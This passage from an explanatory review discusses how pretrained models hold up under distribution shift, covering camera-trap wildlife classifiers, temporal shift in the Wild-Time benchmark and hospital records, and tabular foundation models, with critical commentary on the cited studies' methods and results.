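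With five labelled examples per species, DINOv2 almost matched BioCLIP 2, even though it had never learned the names of species. The difference was within the margin of error. In Stevens's test on iWildCam, which trained a classifier on the task's labels, DINOv2 scored 30.5 and BioCLIP 2 scored 24.7. That version of DINOv2 was larger, which may explain part of its lead. CLIP, which is closer in size to BioCLIP 2, scored 23.2. Biological pretraining seems to help most when a user has no labelled photographs, and its advantage shrinks or disappears when labels are available.

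Fergus's experiments also suggest that a good pretrained model needs few labels from the region. Fine-tuning on 4,270 cropped images, about 150 per class, gave about the same accuracy on the MammalWeb photographs as fine-tuning on all 42,719. Using the newer DeepFaune model, which is based on DINOv3, added 1.8 points on the full set but made no significant difference on the stricter test. Since extra photographs from the same sites and a better general model both had little effect in these experiments, labelled photographs from additional sites may help more. This is consistent with the WILDS experiments, in which labelled photographs from other cameras raised the iWildCam score by about 12 points.

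These comparisons don't settle whether web images or wildlife images make a model more robust, because the models differ in size and training method as well as data. In the best-controlled comparison so far, Ramanujan and colleagues found similar effective robustness at new cameras after pretraining on ImageNet or iNaturalist, but neither collection consists mainly of camera-trap photographs. A more direct test would pretrain one network on web images and another on an equal number of camera-trap images from many sites, then compare them on photographs from cameras not used to train either network.

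## Tabular records and data from later years

Pretraining data always predates the model's use, no matter how much of it there is. Developers can prepare a model for new hospitals by collecting images from more hospitals, but they can't collect next year's records. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measured the effect on language models by comparing each model's error on text from a given year with the error of a model pretrained on text from the same year. The difference grew steadily with the number of years between the pretraining text and the test text, and it was larger when the test text was the later of the two.

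Most tests of shift over time use old data, which may already be in a newer model's pretraining set. A good result could then partly reflect leakage, as with the WILDS test images. A stricter test also keeps data from the test period out of pretraining.

### Changed inputs and changed labels

Let x be an input and y its label. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes.

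In Yearbook, a collection of American high-school portraits, the shift is mainly in the inputs. A model predicts each student's recorded gender from portraits in which hairstyles, clothes and glasses change over the decades. A model that relies on 1950s hairstyles may fail on later portraits, but one that relies on facial features could still work.

Medical records can change in a similar way when hospitals adopt new codes for the same diseases. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, predictions from diagnosis codes got slightly worse over time, then significantly worse after October 2015, when a new version of the coding system replaced the old one. A pretrained model could help if it had learned which old and new codes mean the same thing.

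The correct label for a research paper's title can change over time. For example, the phrase "neural network attack" used to be popular mainly in computer security, but it gradually became more common in machine learning. Suppose 80% of papers with a certain title belong to security at first and only 30% do later. A classifier that predicts "security" for that title would fall from 80% to 30% accuracy on it. Better features can't prevent this, because features computed from the title alone are the same in both periods. The classifier needs newer labels or other information, such as the paper's date or abstract.

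*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes shifts over time as changing the inputs, the label frequencies and the relation between inputs and labels all at once. The size of a performance drop therefore isn't enough to determine how much of it better features could recover.

### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) assembles five datasets with dated examples, including the hospital database MIMIC-IV, which supplies two tasks. The main evaluation trains a model on everything before a fixed date and tests it on everything after.

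The table reports accuracy for five tasks and ROC-AUC, multiplied by 100, for hospital mortality. ROC-AUC is the same measure as the AUC of the pathology models. Here it measures how well the risk scores rank patients who died above patients who survived. If a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two who survived, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an ROC-AUC of 0.75. The last column shows the score on the later data when training included examples from all years.

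| Task | Training years | Test years | ID | OOD | Drop | OOD, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 91.0 |
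| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average about 11.5 points. Even these are probably larger than usual, because Yao and colleagues tried several dividing dates for each dataset and kept the one with the largest drop. They also left out a weather dataset because it showed no clear drop.

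Training on all years raised the later scores on five tasks, so the later data was not simply harder. On readmission, it lowered the score from 61.3% to 57.2%, so old training data may not be the main reason for the drop on that task. Yao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the shift caused the drops on all six tasks. They also don't mention removing the later training examples from the test set, so some scores in the last column may be too high.

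A second evaluation simulates a model that is updated regularly. The model is trained on each new period in turn, and each version is tested on the next few periods, such as the next ten years for the portraits. Most conclusions matched those from the fixed-date evaluation.

None of the other methods consistently beat ordinary training. Yao and colleagues tested two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SwAV, only on the image datasets. Both scored about 1 point lower than ordinary training on the portraits and more than 9 points lower on the satellite images.

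These results are weak evidence about large-scale pretraining. The self-supervised methods used only the task's own training images and split the usual 3,000 training steps between pretraining and fine-tuning. On the satellite images, this left half as many steps for learning from labels. The ordinary models for satellite images, headlines and paper titles had also received general pretraining already, as had most of the WILDS baselines.

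Updating a model in date order raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, probably because it gave more weight to recent papers. Such a gain would be expected if some of the correct labels had changed. But the same method lowered accuracy on satellite images by almost 10 points.

### Newer pretrained models on photographs and text

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested newer models on yearbook portraits, research papers and Amazon reviews. They kept pretrained models such as CLIP, DINOv3 and BERT fixed and trained only a small final part on data up to a given date. For comparison, they trained other networks on the task's own data.

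The pretrained models lost performance more gradually over time but were less accurate on in-distribution data. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that training on the task teaches a network very specific features, which are accurate at first but go out of date quickly. A model that declines more slowly can still be less accurate in later years if it starts lower. Full fine-tuning might have raised the pretrained models' in-distribution accuracy, but perhaps also made them decline faster.

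The comparison also favours the pretrained models on the portraits, which end in 2013, years before CLIP and DINOv3 appeared, because those models' pretraining could include photographs from the test years. On text, it understates the benefit of pretraining, because even the networks trained on the task used word features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The text results therefore compare different uses of pretraining.

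### Hospital records from later years

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) used electronic health records (EHRs) from Stanford. They pretrained a model only on records from 2009–2012 and tested it on patients admitted up to 2021.

The model treats a patient's history as a sequence of days, each with codes for diagnoses, laboratory tests, drugs and procedures. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next day's codes from the earlier ones. The researchers then freeze the model, use it to summarise each patient as 800 numbers, and train logistic regression on these summaries. The baseline is logistic regression on simpler features that record which codes appeared and how recently.

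The pretrained model had a higher ROC-AUC than the baseline on both familiar and later data when predicting death in hospital, long stays and admission to intensive care. Its performance also declined less on the two tasks where the baseline clearly got worse. For stays of at least seven days, its ROC-AUC fell by 1.3% on average, compared with 4.5% for the baseline. For intensive care, it had fallen by 3.3% by 2017–2021, compared with 8.0% for the baseline.

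The exception was readmission within 30 days, where the pretrained model's ROC-AUC had fallen 7.3% by 2017–2021, compared with 4.4% for the baseline. This may be because readmission depends on hospital practice as well as the patient's health. If practice changes, patients with the same record may have a different chance of returning, and better features can't correct that change in the label.

Guo and colleagues also trained the same kind of network from scratch on each task. The pretrained network ranked patients by risk at least as well on every task, so the gain did not come only from the more complex network. But the pretrained network's probabilities were sometimes less accurate than the baseline's, which could matter to a hospital that acts on a fixed risk threshold.

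Performance in 2020–2021 improved as the pretraining set grew from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. The larger sets also had newer records, with the smallest ending in 2012 and the largest in 2019, so the improvement could come from more patients, newer records, or both.

*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) describes PRISM, a clinical system built around a language model. Its developers trained it on hospital visits up to 2016 and tested it on different patients from 2017 onwards. Its ROC-AUC was 0.859, compared with 0.767 for a small neural network. This advantage is large, but the two systems differ in much more than pretraining, and the language model had probably also learned from text written after 2016.

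Even without pretraining, a model's performance may decline only slightly on data from later years. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a tree-based model predicted deaths in Hong Kong intensive care units in 2018. Its ROC-AUC was 0.852 when trained on 2008 records and 0.878 when trained on 2017 records. The ten-year-old data was still almost as useful as recent data, so there was little lost performance for pretraining to recover.

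In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026) predicted when doctors would change or stop antibiotics for children in intensive care. The study included pretrained models, but its overall conclusion was that performance depended more on the data and on how common the outcome was than on model complexity.

### Foundation models for tables

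A tabular foundation model makes predictions for a new table without changing its weights. To assess a loan applicant, for example, a bank gives the model a table of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, together with the new applicant's details. The model compares the rows and columns and estimates

P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)),

where x describes the applicant, y is the unknown outcome and the numbered pairs are the past borrowers. The table of borrowers is called the context, and it takes the place of a training set.

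Many of these models learn from millions of synthetic tables, which a program generates from random causal systems. This teaches them how columns can relate to labels in general, but nothing about actual borrowers. CLIP's pretraining, by contrast, could help by including images like those in the new domain. If the relation between income and repayment has changed since the bank collected its data, the table in the model's context still shows the old relation.

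Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three datasets in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. None of the distribution shifts was from earlier to later years.

| Prediction | Difference between ID and OOD data | Training rows | ID test rows | OOD test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity credit line | Share of borrowers who repay | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
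| Whether a child has a high level of lead in the blood | Household poverty level | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Whether a person votes | Southern US states held out | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

The models generally did worse on the new data, with ROC-AUC gaps from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the shift. Models with higher in-distribution scores also tended to have higher out-of-distribution scores, as in the earlier image experiments.

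Loza and colleagues grouped the models by pretraining data. The group they describe as pretrained on real tables had the highest scores on both ID and OOD data but also the largest average gap between them, about 0.019. The gap was about 0.015 for Mitra, the only model in the mixed group, and 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic tables. The real-table group's better OOD scores thus seem to come from better general performance, not from a smaller drop.

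However, the grouping is doubtful. It counts TabFM as a real-data model, although the paper says elsewhere that TabFM was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables. It also counts TabPFN v2 as one, although *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes that model as pretrained on synthetic data. The results therefore can't show whether real tables make better pretraining data.

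The differences between the groups are also very small for a study of three datasets. The credit dataset has only 278 ID test rows. If about half of those borrowers repaid, the standard error of an ROC-AUC near 0.72 would be roughly 0.03, which is larger than any group's average gap. The study also doesn't compare against models without pretraining, so it doesn't show whether a bank would do better with an ordinary tree-based model.

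Cheng and colleagues made that comparison for TabPFN v2. They found it suitable for small datasets in which only the inputs change, but its performance fell substantially when the relation between inputs and labels changed. Tree-based models remained the best general choice. This is consistent with the argument that better pretraining can't supply labels that have changed since the data was collected.

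*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, the broadest test on later data. It compares 11 models on 142 tabular datasets, some of which require predictions for later periods. Some of the paper's authors work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN. Foundation models initially looked weak on the datasets split by time, but 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for size and other properties, the split by time no longer had a significant effect on how the best foundation model ranked against its rivals. A foundation model's low rank on later data can therefore result from difficulty with large tables rather than from changes in the data over time.

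New groups, such as customers or hospitals absent from the training data, remained a significant weakness even after this adjustment. Some of the weakness may come from how the benchmark prepares grouped data, since one version of TabPFN improved substantially without that preparation.
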